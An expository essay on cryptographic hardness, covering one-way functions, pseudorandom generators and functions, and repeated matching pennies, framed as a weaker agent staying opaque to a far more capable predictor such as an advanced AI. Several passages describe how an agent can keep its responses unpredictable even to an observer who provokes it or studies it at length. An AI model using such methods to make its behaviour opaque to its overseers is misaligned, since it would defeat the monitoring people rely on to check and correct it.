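# Cryptographic hardness as a source of opacity between unequal reasoners

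## Background: unequal reasoners, secrets and hard problems

Cryptography is the study of how to keep information secret, and how to verify its origin, when an adversary is listening. Most cryptography in daily use relies on computational hardness, meaning that the adversary has enough data to work out the secret but would take too long to do so. The protection therefore depends on what the adversary can compute. An advanced AI system might compute vastly more than a person or a smaller machine. There is a long history of mathematical work, and some recent evidence, on how well the protection holds up across gaps like this.

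The game of matching pennies makes the question concrete. In each round, two players secretly choose heads or tails, then reveal their choices together. One player, the predictor, wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The other, the agent, gets the opposite. Suppose the agent runs on a cheap laptop, while the predictor has a trillion times its computing power and may study every past round before choosing. If the predictor guesses right with probability p, it earns an average of 2p − 1 per round, which is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.2 at p = 0.6, and 1 if it always guesses right. The agent wants to keep p at 0.5. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) chose this game in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* because it isolates what randomness does for a player. In its only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone), both players toss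 a fair coin every round, so each uses one random bit per round.

An agent is opaque when nobody can predict its secrets or next moves noticeably better than by guessing from public information. Choosing each move by tossing a fair coin makes an agent fully opaque, however much computing power the predictor has, because past rounds carry no information about the next toss. But playing a thousand rounds this way takes a thousand random bits, and a program that only follows fixed rules can't produce any of its own.

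### Two ways to stay unpredictable

The one-time pad encrypts a message with a key, which is a random string of the same length that the sender and receiver share in advance. Young, in *A Perfect Cipher*, credits the idea to Miller in 1882 and, independently, to Vernam and Mauborgne in 1917. The sender compares message and key bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Message 10110 with key 11010 gives the ciphertext 01100, and the receiver repeats the operation with the same key to recover the message. An eavesdropper who sees 01100 can try all 32 possible keys, but they yield all 32 possible messages. Key 01100 gives 00000, for example, and key 10011 gives 11111. More computing power would not help the eavesdropper tell which message was sent.

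Shannon named this property perfect secrecy in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the 1949 paper that gave the subject much of its mathematics. A cipher has perfect secrecy when seeing the ciphertext does not change the probabilities an eavesdropper assigns to the possible messages. Shannon also proved that this requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so every bit hidden uses up a bit of key. The two parties cannot save key by using the pad twice, because comparing the two ciphertexts cancels the key and reveals the difference between the two messages.

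That proof rules out perfect secrecy with a key shorter than the message, so most of modern cryptography accepts something weaker. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, set the one-time pad aside as impractical for most purposes and looked for systems with only a few hundred bits of key. They explained that the two kinds of system differ in how much information the ciphertext gives an eavesdropper. The ciphertext XMD, from a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, could stand for *now*, *and* or *the*, and no amount of computing will decide between them. A long ciphertext under a short key normally fits only one message. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of English are enough for this simple substitution cipher. With that much ciphertext, the eavesdropper normally has enough information to determine the message, but still has to do the computation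 to find it.

Cryptographers call security statistical if it holds against opponents with unlimited computing power, and computational if it holds only against those with limited computing power. The one-time pad has statistical security in its strictest form, because it leaks nothing. In the guessing game, an agent seeking computational security tosses a coin a few hundred times at the start and keeps the results as its seed. It then runs a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can tell from coin flips, and takes its moves from the output. After somewhat more rounds than the seed has bits, usually only one seed fits the moves on record. A predictor that found this seed would win every later round, so the agent relies on the assumption that the predictor cannot find it in time.

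### One-way functions

The bet requires problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. Shannon noted that this requirement is unusual, since people in most fields look for problems they can solve, whereas the problem of designing a good cipher is "essentially one of finding difficult problems". The modern version of the requirement is the one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

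Multiplication is the usual candidate for an operation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* gives the example 6,547 × 7,079, which anyone can work out on paper as 46,346,213. Recovering the two primes from 46,346,213 by trial division, which tries one prime after another, takes more than 800 divisions. For two 300-digit primes, schoolbook multiplication takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, while trial division of the product would mean trying roughly 10^297 primes. Mathematicians know far quicker ways to factor, but nobody has published one for ordinary computers that counts as efficient.

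A procedure is "efficient", or runs in polynomial time, if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the key in bits. Doubling the key length multiplies the work by eight for a procedure that takes n^3 steps, while adding a single bit doubles the work for one that takes 2^n steps. At n = 100, the first takes a million steps and the second takes about 10^30.

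The definition also has to allow for luck, because an attacker can always guess. A probability is negligible if, for every fixed power c, it falls below 1/n^c once the key length n is large enough. Blindly guessing an n-bit key succeeds with probability 1/2^n, which is negligible. A probability of 1/n^10 is small but not negligible, and it exceeds 1/2^n from 59 bits onwards. Cryptographers use this threshold because an attacker who makes any efficient number of attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, still has only a negligible chance of ever succeeding.

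Budinich and Fortnow put these pieces together in the standard way. Take a function f that an efficient procedure can compute. Somebody picks an n-bit input x at random, computes y = f(x), and hands y to an attacker D, who must answer with an input that f maps to y. The function is one-way if, for every efficient attacker D,

Pr[ f(D(y)) = y ] < 1/n^c for every c > 0 and all sufficiently large n.

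The attacker succeeds by finding any input that gives y, even if it is not the original x. Because x is chosen at random, a function that is hard to reverse only on a few rare inputs does not qualify. The multiplication example therefore has to start from large primes, because a typical product of two arbitrary numbers has small factors that anyone can find.

This definition ignores constant factors, which matters when the players have unequal power. A predictor that takes a trillion steps for each of the agent's is still an efficient attacker, so the definition covers it once the key is long enough. But the definition only describes how difficulty grows with key length, and guarantees nothing about a key of 100 bits or any other particular length.

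Nobody has proved that any function is one-way. A proof would settle P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, by showing that computers cannot efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. The attacker can easily check a proposed answer by computing f on it and comparing the result with y, so if P equalled NP, finding an answer would also be easy and f would not be one-way. Nobody knows whether one-way functions must exist if P and NP differ. That difference would guarantee only that some problem has some hard instances, while cryptography needs hard instances that a user can produce on demand, at random, almost every time.

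Cryptographers have candidate one-way functions from unrelated parts of mathematics. A fast factoring method would rule out multiplication but not the others. Quanta Magazine describes two attempts to find a more fundamental basis for one-way functions. In 1985 Leonid Levin constructed a function that is guaranteed to be one-way if any function is, but it was too artificial to teach researchers much. Later Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass connected one-way functions to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if a time-limited version of this quantity, which counts only reasonably fast programs, is hard to approximate for many strings. Complexity theorists had their own reasons to think that problem is hard, so each belief now supports the other, though neither has been proved.

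Much of cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers can use them to build private-key encryption, digital signatures, pseudorandom generators, and commitment schemes, which work like digital sealed envelopes. If one-way functions do not exist, a sufficiently able opponent can break all of these, and the agent must go back to tossing a coin every round.

### Public methods, secret keys

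In the guessing game, the predictor knows exactly how the agent turns its seed into moves and lacks only the seed. This follows a rule that Reyzin, in *Information-Theoretic Encryption*, traces to Auguste Kerckhoffs. Kerckhoffs suggested in 1883 that the key is the only part of a cipher one can hope to keep secret, and that designers should assume the enemy knows the rest. On this view, a key picks one transformation from a publicly known family, and a seed does the same for a generator.

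Shannon gave two reasons to assume that the enemy knows the system, even if real codebreakers often do not. First, the assumption concedes less than it seems to, because if the enemy is unsure which of three ciphers is in use, the choice of cipher can count as part of the key. Second, the assumption is cautious, since a designer has to expect the enemy to learn how the system works eventually. Diffie and Hellman added that an opponent can learn the system by studying a device that runs it, and that many commercial users need a common public standard anyway.

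Shannon compared the rule to the convention in game theory that one's opponent finds out one's strategy, and the comparison applies directly to matching pennies. If anything, a gap in capability strengthens the case for the rule, because a predictor much cleverer than the agent might well reconstruct the agent's program from its habits or from knowledge of the people who built it. It cannot reconstruct coin tosses that way, provided the agent really made them and revealed nothing about them. A good predictor will notice an odd rule of thumb or a preference for tails after a loss, so the agent should treat such habits as public from the start.

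### More steps or a better method

"More capable" can mean that a predictor carries out more steps of the procedures everyone knows, or that it has a better procedure. These are very different threats, and Shannon's arithmetic for the substitution cipher shows how different. A key for that cipher is one of the 26! possible rearrangements of the alphabet, which takes about 88 bits to write down. He imagined an electronic device that tries one key every microsecond, and found that it would need about 3 × 10^12 years, on average, to reach the right one. (He rounded 26! to 2 × 10^26. The true value is nearer 4 × 10^26, which doubles the wait.)

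If that device were a trillion times faster, the wait would drop to three years, or six with the correction. So computing power can matter a great deal against a key of fixed size.

Codebreakers count letters instead of trying every key. Shannon estimated that in a ciphertext of 200 letters, the counts sort nearly all the letters into four frequency groups, which alone cuts the number of possible keys by a factor of a trillion. Against this cipher, a few minutes of counting by hand helps as much as the predictor's entire advantage in hardware. Other tests can narrow the possibilities further. If each test could rule out half of the remaining keys, 88 tests in all would be enough to find the right one.

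Lengthening the key does little to stop the halving method. Going from 88 bits to 176 makes exhaustive search take 2^88 times as long, but the halving method needs only 176 tests instead of 88. The method works because the cipher's structure lets a codebreaker test one piece of the key at a time, such as a guess at a single letter. Some other methods reduce the work of an attack but still leave it growing faster than any fixed power of the key length. A longer key can then restore the lost security, though it also makes the cipher take more work to use.

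It is hard to rule out every easy attack on a cipher. Shannon wrote that a cipher must do more than resist the standard attacks: "we must be sure that no method whatever will break the system easily". He suggested building ciphers so that breaking them requires solving a problem known to be laborious, which is roughly what cryptographers went on to do. But they have no proof that the underlying problem is laborious, so their confidence comes from a history of failed attacks, which can mislead. In 1868 the mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, called the Vigenère cipher unbreakable after more than three centuries of failed attempts. According to Quanta Magazine, a German infantry officer named Friedrich Kasiski had broken it five years earlier, in a book that hardly anyone noticed.

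Encryption's record since the 1970s looks better, and it is unclear why. Lance Fortnow asked in *Why Can't We Break Cryptography* (2025) how encryption had stayed secure while new algorithms and machine learning made so much progress on translation, Go, protein folding and the travelling salesman problem. (He made an exception for quantum computers, which could attack some protocols if built at scale.) He suggested that machine learning works by compression, removing noise to find structure, and that well-made ciphertext looks so random that there is no structure it can find. He offered this as the beginnings of a theory and called the matter "still a big mystery". He was writing in April 2025, before the AI cryptanalysis of 2026.

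The agent at the pennies table can estimate the predictor's hardware and choose a seed accordingly, but it has no comparable way to estimate what the predictor has discovered. Proofs can cover every efficient predictor, including those using methods nobody has thought of, but only if the hardness assumption is true. Calculations can show how much extra hardware a given key withstands under the best known attack. Experiments measure how well particular systems do on particular tasks, and case records show how trusted assumptions and working systems have failed in practice.

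## What indistinguishability proves about every efficient predictor

Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, used a betting game to explain how randomness depends on computing power. One player tosses a fair coin and the other bets on how it will land. If the bettor chooses before the toss, he wins half the time. If he chooses while the coin is spinning, the laws of motion already determine the outcome, but he still wins only half the time because he can't solve the equations before the coin lands, even with a pocket calculator. With a powerful computer that photographs the coin and calculates its speed and momentum, he might win 51% of the time.

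An agent can use a pseudorandom generator to choose its moves in matching pennies. A predictor facing this agent is in a similar position to the player betting on the spinning coin, because the seed has already determined every later move.

### A definition of looking random

To make "looks random" precise, cryptographers imagine a test, which is a program that reads a string of bits and outputs 1 or 0. They run it on strings from two sources, X and Y, and compare how often it outputs 1. The difference is the test's advantage. Two sources of n-bit strings are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient test C and every c > 0,

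| Pr[ C(X) = 1 ] − Pr[ C(Y) = 1 ] | < 1/n^c for all sufficiently large n.

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage in telling them apart. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient algorithm that turns a shorter random seed into n bits that are indistinguishable, in this sense, from n coin tosses.

For example, a test might output 1 whenever more than half of the tosses are heads. On strings of 1,000 fair tosses, it outputs 1 about half the time. On strings of the same length from a source that gives heads 60% of the time, it almost always outputs 1, so the test's advantage is about one half and the source fails.

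The definition is demanding because it covers every efficient test, including ones nobody has written. Older generators only had to pass a standard list of tests. The linear congruential generator multiplies the last number by a constant, adds a second constant, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. Its output passes many of the usual statistical tests, but Blum and Micali cite a proof by Plumstead that an observer can infer the sequence without knowing any of the three constants. An agent using this generator would look random to most statisticians but would still lose to a predictor using Plumstead's method.

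### From hidden messages to unpredictable bits

The definition grew partly out of the problem of playing poker over the telephone, which requires encrypting the cards so that nothing about a hidden card leaks. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (1982), Goldwasser and Micali pointed out that a function can be hard to invert and still leak a lot of information. They compared this to covering one's face with a handkerchief, which doesn't stop an observer from recognising his own mother or seeing everyone else's height and hair colour.

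The function f that sends x to the remainder after dividing 2^x by 11 has such a leak. With a large, suitably chosen prime in place of 11, reversing this kind of function is the discrete logarithm problem, which mathematicians believe is hard. But the even values of x from 2 to 10 give 4, 5, 9, 3 and 1, which are exactly the nonzero squares modulo 11, and there is a fast test for squares modulo any prime. So anyone can tell from f(x) whether x is even, and an agent that published f(x) and then played the last bit of x would lose every time, even though x as a whole stayed hidden.

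*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) sets a stricter standard for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. The standard requires that no efficient procedure can find two messages whose encryptions an efficient eavesdropper can tell apart. A scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way fails, because the eavesdropper can encrypt "yes" and "no" herself and see which result matches the ciphertext she intercepted. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme therefore encrypts with random bits, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

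They then proved that any scheme meeting this standard hides all partial information. Suppose the message is a random playing card and the eavesdropper wants to know whether it is a heart. Without the ciphertext, her best guess is "no", which is right 75% of the time. Seeing the ciphertext doesn't let any efficient eavesdropper do noticeably better. The same is true of any other question about the message, including questions that no computer could answer even from the message itself.

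Blum and Micali set a similar requirement for sequences of bits. A generator passes their next-bit test if no efficient predictor that has the generator's program and the first i − 1 bits, but not the seed, can guess bit i with probability noticeably above 1/2. The agent in the pennies game needs a generator that passes this test.

Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator passes the next-bit test if and only if it passes every efficient test, which is what indistinguishability requires. So if no efficient predictor can guess any next bit noticeably better than chance, no efficient test of the whole string can detect an overall pattern, such as too few long runs of heads.

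### The hybrid argument

One half of Yao's theorem shows that a successful next-bit predictor can be turned into a test that distinguishes a generator's output from coin tosses. Suppose a predictor guesses bit 40 of the output from the first 39 bits and is right 51% of the time. The test runs the predictor on the first 39 bits of a string and outputs 1 if the guess matches bit 40. It outputs 1 on 51% of the generator's strings and 50% of coin-toss strings, an advantage of 0.01. The other half of the theorem shows that if any efficient test works, then some next-bit predictor works too, which is why *Cryptography* (Stinson, 1995) calls a next-bit predictor a universal test.

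For that half, suppose a test T outputs 1 more often on the generator's strings than on coin tosses, and the difference in probability is e. (If it outputs 1 less often, swap its answers.) Now define a series of mixed sources, known as hybrids. The hybrid H_i takes its first i bits from the generator and the other n − i from coin tosses, so H_0 is all coin tosses and H_n is all generator output. Let p_i be the probability that T outputs 1 on a string from H_i. Then

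e = p_n − p_0 = (p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_n − p_{n−1}).

These n differences add up to e, so p_i − p_{i−1} is at least e/n for some position i. H_{i−1} and H_i differ only in whether bit i comes from a coin or from the generator, so T's answer must carry some information about bit i. A predictor that has seen the first i − 1 bits of real output can extract that information as follows.

1. Toss a coin to get a provisional guess b for bit i.
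2. Toss n − i more coins to fill in the rest of the string.
3. Run T on the completed string.
4. Predict b if T outputs 1, and the opposite of b if T outputs 0.

When b happens to be right, the completed string is a sample from H_i, so T outputs 1 with probability p_i. Let r be the probability that T outputs 1 when b is wrong. Since b is right half the time, and a string with a random bit in position i is a sample from H_{i−1}, we have p_{i−1} = (p_i + r)/2, which means r = 2p_{i−1} − p_i. The prediction is correct if b is right and T outputs 1, or if b is wrong and T outputs 0. The probability of this is

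½ p_i + ½ (1 − r) = ½ + (p_i − p_{i−1}) ≥ ½ + e/n.

Suppose the strings are 1,000 bits long, and T outputs 1 on 60% of the generator's strings and 50% of coin-toss strings. Then e is 0.1, and in at least one round the predictor is right at least 50.01% of the time. It doesn't need to know which round, because it can follow the same procedure in all of them. Its average winnings in round i are 2(p_i − p_{i−1}), which add up to 2e over the game. So a predictor that uses T this way turns a 10-percentage-point advantage on the whole string into an average gain of 0.2 points over a thousand rounds of pennies.

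The division by n doesn't matter for the theory, because if e is at least 1/n^c, then e/n is at least 1/n^(c+1), which is still not negligible. It does matter for a generator of fixed size. If we know only that no predictor has an advantage of more than one in a million on any single bit, a test of all 1,000 bits could still have an advantage of one in a thousand.

Goldwasser and Micali applied the same idea to messages. One can turn any message into another of the same length by changing one bit at a time. If two messages differ in d bits, and the probability that an eavesdropper's test outputs 1 differs by e between them, then at least one of the d single-bit changes must shift that probability by at least e/d.

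### What a reduction claims

To show that a generator passes these tests, Blum and Micali gave a reduction, a procedure that would turn a successful predictor into an algorithm for a problem that people believe is hard. Yao's theorem doesn't show that any generator passes them.

The generator needs a one-way function f that is a permutation, meaning that every k-bit string is the output for exactly one k-bit input. It also needs a bit b(x) that is easy to compute from x, but that no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) noticeably better than chance. The agent picks a random seed x and computes the chain x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on, with one value for each round of the game. It then computes the bit b for each value and plays these bits in reverse order.

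Suppose a predictor beats this agent noticeably often. Then anyone who has y = f(x), for an unknown random x, can use the predictor to guess b(x):

1. Compute y, f(y), f(f(y)) and so on, and the bit b for each.
2. Put these bits in reverse order. They are the moves the agent would have made just before playing b(x).
3. Give them to the predictor and ask for the next move, which is b(x).

The predictor is right noticeably more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption about b. Blum and Micali also showed that anyone who could guess their chosen bit of a discrete logarithm this well could compute the whole logarithm. If a predictor is right with probability above 1/2 + ε, their reduction computes the logarithm for a fraction ε of the primes of a given length, in expected time polynomial in that length and in 1/ε.

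To play the bits in reverse, the agent has to know in advance how long the game will last. Yao's theorem makes reversal unnecessary. It shows that a sequence nobody can efficiently predict in one direction passes every efficient test, including tests that read it from right to left, so it is unpredictable in the other direction too. Stanford's *The Blum-Micali Generator* gives the forward version, in which the agent outputs the bit b, applies f, and repeats.

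This left open which one-way functions are good enough. Yao extended the construction to every one-way permutation in 1982, although Leonid Levin later supplied some missing steps in the proof. In *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (1999), Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues dropped the remaining conditions and proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

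A generator that doubles the length of its seed is a one-way function. If an efficient algorithm could often recover a seed from the generator's output, we could use it to test whether a string came from the generator. The test would run the algorithm on the string, run the generator on the seed it finds, and output 1 if the generator's output matches the string. With a 100-bit seed and 200 bits of output, a string of coin tosses has a matching seed with probability at most 1/2^100, so the test would almost never output 1 on coin tosses.

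The other direction is much harder. Håstad and colleagues start with a hidden bit that works for a slightly padded version of any one-way function. The bit is 0 if a random subset of the bits of x contains an even number of 1s, and 1 if it contains an odd number. They use this bit to build a function whose output appears, to an efficient observer, to contain more randomness than it does. They then combine many independent copies to get output that appears to contain more randomness than went in. Hash functions, which mix many bits down to fewer, smooth this output into bits that look like fair coin tosses.

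Holenstein's *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions* states that this construction needs a random seed whose length grows as n^8 for an n-bit one-way function. For n = 100, ignoring constant factors, the seed is 10^16 bits, or more than a petabyte. *Efficiency Improvements in Constructing Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions* (Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan, 2013) gives a simpler construction with better parameters. The theorem is useful mainly because it settles which assumption the agent needs. An agent that wanted to play pennies would use a more specialised generator.

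### When the observer chooses the situation

A generator gives the agent a list of moves, which is enough for matching pennies. In many other settings the agent has to respond to events, and an observer may be able to set up situations to study its responses. To follow a fully random policy, the agent would toss coins for every possible situation and write the results in a table. If it takes 100 bits to describe a situation, the table needs 2^100 entries.

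Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions*, showed how to replace the table with a short key. Starting from any one-way function, they constructed a family of pseudorandom functions, one for each k-bit key, that are easy to compute with the key. An efficient observer without the key cannot tell such a function from a completely random one, even if it can request the function's value on any inputs and choose each input after seeing the earlier answers.

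The construction uses a generator that doubles the length of its input. To find the value for a particular situation, the agent applies the generator to the key and splits the result in half. It keeps the left half if the first bit of the situation is 0, and the right half if it is 1. It then applies the generator to the half it kept, chooses again using the second bit, and repeats this until it has used every bit. A 100-bit situation takes 100 applications of the generator, and the agent never has to store the 2^100 possible results.

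An agent can apply a keyed function to the full history of its interaction, including everything the other party has done, and use the first bit of the result to choose its move. An observer that spends a thousand rounds provoking the agent learns nothing useful about how the agent will respond to a history the observer hasn't seen yet. If the observer could predict that response noticeably better than by guessing, it could tell the function from a random one, because nobody can predict a random function on a new input.

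The agent's moves are hard to predict only when the history is new. Even a random function returns the same output for the same input, so an observer that can reset the agent to an earlier state and replay the same events will see the same move again. Adding a round counter to the input helps if histories repeat by chance, but not if the observer can also reset the counter. In that case, the agent would need fresh randomness.

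### Limits on learning

An observer that tries to predict an agent's new behaviour from past examples is doing what machine-learning researchers call learning from examples. Kearns and Valiant noted in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that pseudorandom functions already limit such learning. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a polynomial-size circuit can compute.

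Their own argument treats an eavesdropper on public-key encryption as a student. She has the public encryption program, so she can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each pair of ciphertext and message gives her a worked example of decryption. Decryption is also a simple function, since a small circuit with the private key built in can compute it. If she could learn this function efficiently from her examples, she would break the encryption.

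They then looked for the simplest functions that are still this hard to learn. They proved that an efficient algorithm for learning Boolean formulae, finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states) or constant-depth threshold circuits, which they described as simplified neural networks, could break the RSA encryption scheme and factor a widely studied class of large numbers. This holds even if the learner does only slightly better than guessing, and however it represents what it has learned. Letting the learner choose its own examples doesn't always help. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Michael Kharitonov proved similar limits for several classes, including Boolean formulae and constant-depth threshold circuits, when the learner can ask for the answer on any input.

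These results are compatible with machine learning working well in practice. Kearns and Valiant used a definition of learning that requires an algorithm to succeed on every function in a class, under every probability distribution over examples. They proved that the algorithm fails on some functions in the class. The functions that produce speech or chess positions might be much easier to learn, and so might the habits of an agent that chooses its moves without a key. An agent is protected from prediction only if it deliberately uses a random key to choose its behaviour from the hard functions.

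### Which predictors the proofs cover

If the hardness assumption is true, the agent is safe from any predictor that is efficient in the technical sense, whatever its capability. The reduction runs the predictor as a subroutine and uses only its answers, so the proof applies equally to a statistical formula, a neural network, a program that nobody understands, or a method that nobody has thought of yet.

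But the proof can't rule out that a very capable predictor might also be good at finding fast ways to invert functions. It shows that a method for predicting the agent would also give a method for inverting f, so our confidence that the agent is unpredictable can't reasonably exceed our confidence that f is one-way. "Whatever its capability" is justified only if the assumption that f is one-way holds against discoveries by reasoners much better at mathematics than we are.

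As with one-way functions, the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular seed length. Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* gives a version for particular generators, in which a generator is (t, ε)-secure if no test running in time t has an advantage of ε or more. Choosing a key length means choosing t and ε for the opponents one expects.

A predictor might also do most of its computation before the game begins. Blum and Micali covered this case by defining predictors as circuits, as Budinich and Fortnow did later. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates that handles inputs of one length. The definition allows a different circuit for each length and requires no common procedure for building them, so a circuit can have any information built into it as long as its size stays polynomial. Cryptographers call this information advice, and call security against such circuits non-uniform.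 Finding the advice can take any amount of time, so the definition covers an AI system that spent a century studying the generator, provided its trained weights aren't too large.

The agent has to choose its seed at random after training, since otherwise the advice could contain the seed. It must also choose the hard problem at random. If every agent relied on the difficulty of factoring the same published number, a predictor could have the two factors built in.

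Non-uniform security requires the stronger assumption that circuits with advice cannot invert f either. Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby treated the two cases separately in an earlier version of the theorem on generators. They constructed generators secure against small circuits from functions that are hard for small circuits to invert. For security against fast algorithms, they used functions that are hard for fast algorithms to invert and that also meet an extra condition.

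None of these proofs covers a predictor with unlimited time, which can try every seed. Håstad and colleagues explain this in terms of entropy, which measures how much randomness a source contains. The output from a 100-bit seed never has more than 100 bits of entropy, even if it is a million bits long. It appears to have more only because the observer's computing power is limited.

The proofs also give no protection if the assumption is false. If somebody finds a fast way to invert the agent's function, the agent can switch to a generator based on a different function, but that won't protect moves it has already committed to with the old seed. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, proved that if one-way functions don't exist at all, an efficient player can gain a noticeable edge in any repeated two-player zero-sum game in which the opponent's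 supply of randomness grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

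## Repeated matching pennies against a stronger opponent

When an agent runs short of randomness, its loss depends on what its opponent can compute. Budinich and Fortnow first considered an opponent with unlimited time, because they could then calculate the loss exactly.

### A predictor with unlimited time

Budinich and Fortnow proved that if an agent has only n(1 − γ) of the n random bits it needs for n rounds of matching pennies, a computationally unlimited opponent can win at least γ points per round on average. Against such an opponent, an agent with half the bits it needs loses at least half a point per round on average, and an agent with no random bits loses every round.

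The predictor uses a majority vote. It knows the agent's program, so it can list every possible seed and work out what the agent would play under each. In every round it plays the move that most of the remaining seeds would produce, then rules out the seeds that would have produced a different move from the agent's.

For example, suppose the agent has two random bits for four rounds, and its program turns the four possible seeds into these moves:

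| Seed | Agent's moves | Predictor's total winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | H H T T | 2 |
| 01 | H T H T | 2 |
| 10 | H T T H | 4 |
| 11 | T H H H | 2 |

The predictor opens with heads because three of the four seeds produce heads. If the agent plays tails, its seed must be 11, and the predictor wins the other three rounds. If the agent plays heads, the predictor chooses tails in the second round because two of the three remaining seeds produce tails. In each later round, it chooses the move that most of the remaining seeds produce, or tails if they are evenly split. It wins 2.5 points on average over the four rounds, and the theorem guarantees at least 2.

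The vote works because every round pays the predictor in points, in information, or in both. If a fraction p of the remaining seeds agree on the next move, the predictor expects to win 2p − 1 points. The number of bits it expects to learn about the seed is

h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

If the remaining seeds split evenly on the next move, the predictor expects no points but learns one bit. If they all agree, it wins one point and learns nothing, and if three quarters agree, it expects 0.5 points and 0.81 bits. Expected points and bits sum to at least 1 in every round, so they total at least n over n rounds. The seed contains only n(1 − γ) bits, so the predictor must expect to win at least γn points. Budinich and Fortnow wrote this as a potential function, the predictor's winnings so far minus the logarithm of the number of remaining seeds, and showed that it rises by at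 least 1 per round on average.

With 128 random bits and 1,000 rounds, γ is 0.872, so the predictor's expected score is at least 872 points. Each wrong guess rules out at least half of the remaining seeds, so the predictor can guess wrong at most 128 times and scores at least 744 points even in the worst case.

To do this, the predictor has to take a majority vote over 2^128 seeds, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried 10^18 seeds a second would need about 10^13 years to compute the vote for the first round. Budinich and Fortnow pointed out that finding the majority can require solving #P-hard problems, which involve counting a puzzle's solutions, not just deciding whether one exists. An efficient shortcut that works for every program is therefore unlikely.

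A generator doesn't help the agent against an unlimited predictor. The agent could instead toss a fair coin in each of the first 128 rounds and play heads from then on. The best predictor would win 872 points, which is the minimum that the theorem guarantees, so the agent could not do better with 128 bits. Budinich and Fortnow used a similar plan to show that the game has an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than γ per round by switching strategy, if and only if both players have n(1 − γ) random bits.

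### Biased coins and other zero-sum games

Hubáček and colleagues proved the same bound for agents with any source of randomness, measuring the randomness by its entropy. A thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time contain about 971 bits of entropy, so the theorem guarantees the predictor a win of only 0.029 a round. But a predictor that always guesses heads wins 0.2 a round. The agent would lose only 0.029 a round if it used the same amount of entropy as 971 fair tosses and played 29 fixed moves.

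Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada found the general rule in 2000, as Hubáček and colleagues noted. For a two-player zero-sum game, let U(h) be the best average payoff a player can guarantee in a single round with at most h bits of entropy. If we plot U against h and stretch a string over the top of the graph, bridging any dips, the string's height at h is the best average payoff a player can guarantee in long games with h bits per round. Where the string bridges a dip, the player does best by using its bits unevenly across rounds, as with the 971 fair tosses and 29 fixed moves. In matching pennies, the string runs straight from −1 at zero bits to 0 at one bit, so a player with 0.128 bits per round can guarantee an average of only −0.872.

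The same weakness appears in every two-player zero-sum game that requires players to randomise. Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits per round, so 1,000 rounds take 1,585 bits. Hubáček and colleagues showed that a player who falls short by a fixed fraction loses at least some fixed amount per round to an unlimited opponent, however long the game lasts. Their proof counts the rounds in which the player is short. A player with half the entropy it needs must play at least a third of its rounds with three-quarters of the required entropy or less, and a best-responding opponent profits from each of these. (Some games that are not zero-sum need only a constant number of random bits, whatever their length.)

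### When both players are efficient

A predictor limited to polynomial time can't try every seed, so a short seed may be enough to keep play unpredictable. Budinich and Fortnow proved that, for players limited to polynomial time, near-equilibria with few random bits exist if and only if one-way functions exist. Here "few" means n^δ bits for n rounds, for any δ > 0, and "near" means that neither player can gain more than 1/n^k per round by switching to another efficient strategy, for any fixed k and all large enough n. With δ = 1/3, a million rounds would take 100 bits, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that a million is large enough.

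If one-way functions exist, both players can run a pseudorandom generator and play its output. An efficient strategy that beat the generator by more than 1/n^k per round on average would have to win by at least that much in some round. It would then be a successful next-bit predictor, and no efficient predictor of this kind exists for a pseudorandom generator.

If one-way functions don't exist, neither do pseudorandom generators, so by Yao's theorem each player can efficiently predict some of the other's moves better than chance. Because the game is zero-sum, at least one player is not ahead, and that player would gain by switching to prediction. The original strategies were therefore not in equilibrium.

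Budinich and Fortnow also considered endless games in which later rounds count for less. If each round is worth 99% of the one before, an unlimited predictor gains less than 0.01 points in total from all the rounds after the first 917 fair tosses. If one-way functions exist, efficient players can replace most of these tosses with a generator's output, again once n is large enough.

### When the player with more time hides

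So far, the agent has been the player with less computing time. Budinich and Fortnow also considered the case where the player with more time is the one short of randomness. In their theorem, the slow player can take at most n^k steps for a fixed k. The fast player can take any polynomial number of steps but has only M log n random bits, for a constant M. With n = 1,000 and M = 6, this is about 60 bits, or about 10^18 possible seeds.

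The fast player can hide the pattern in its moves by using a pseudorandom generator that takes longer to run than the slow player's whole time allowance. Complexity theorists developed such generators to reduce the randomness that algorithms need. The construction requires a function that is computable in time exponential in the length of its input, but not by circuits much smaller than that. With such a function, the generator can fool every circuit of size n^k using a seed of about c log n bits, where the constant c depends on k.

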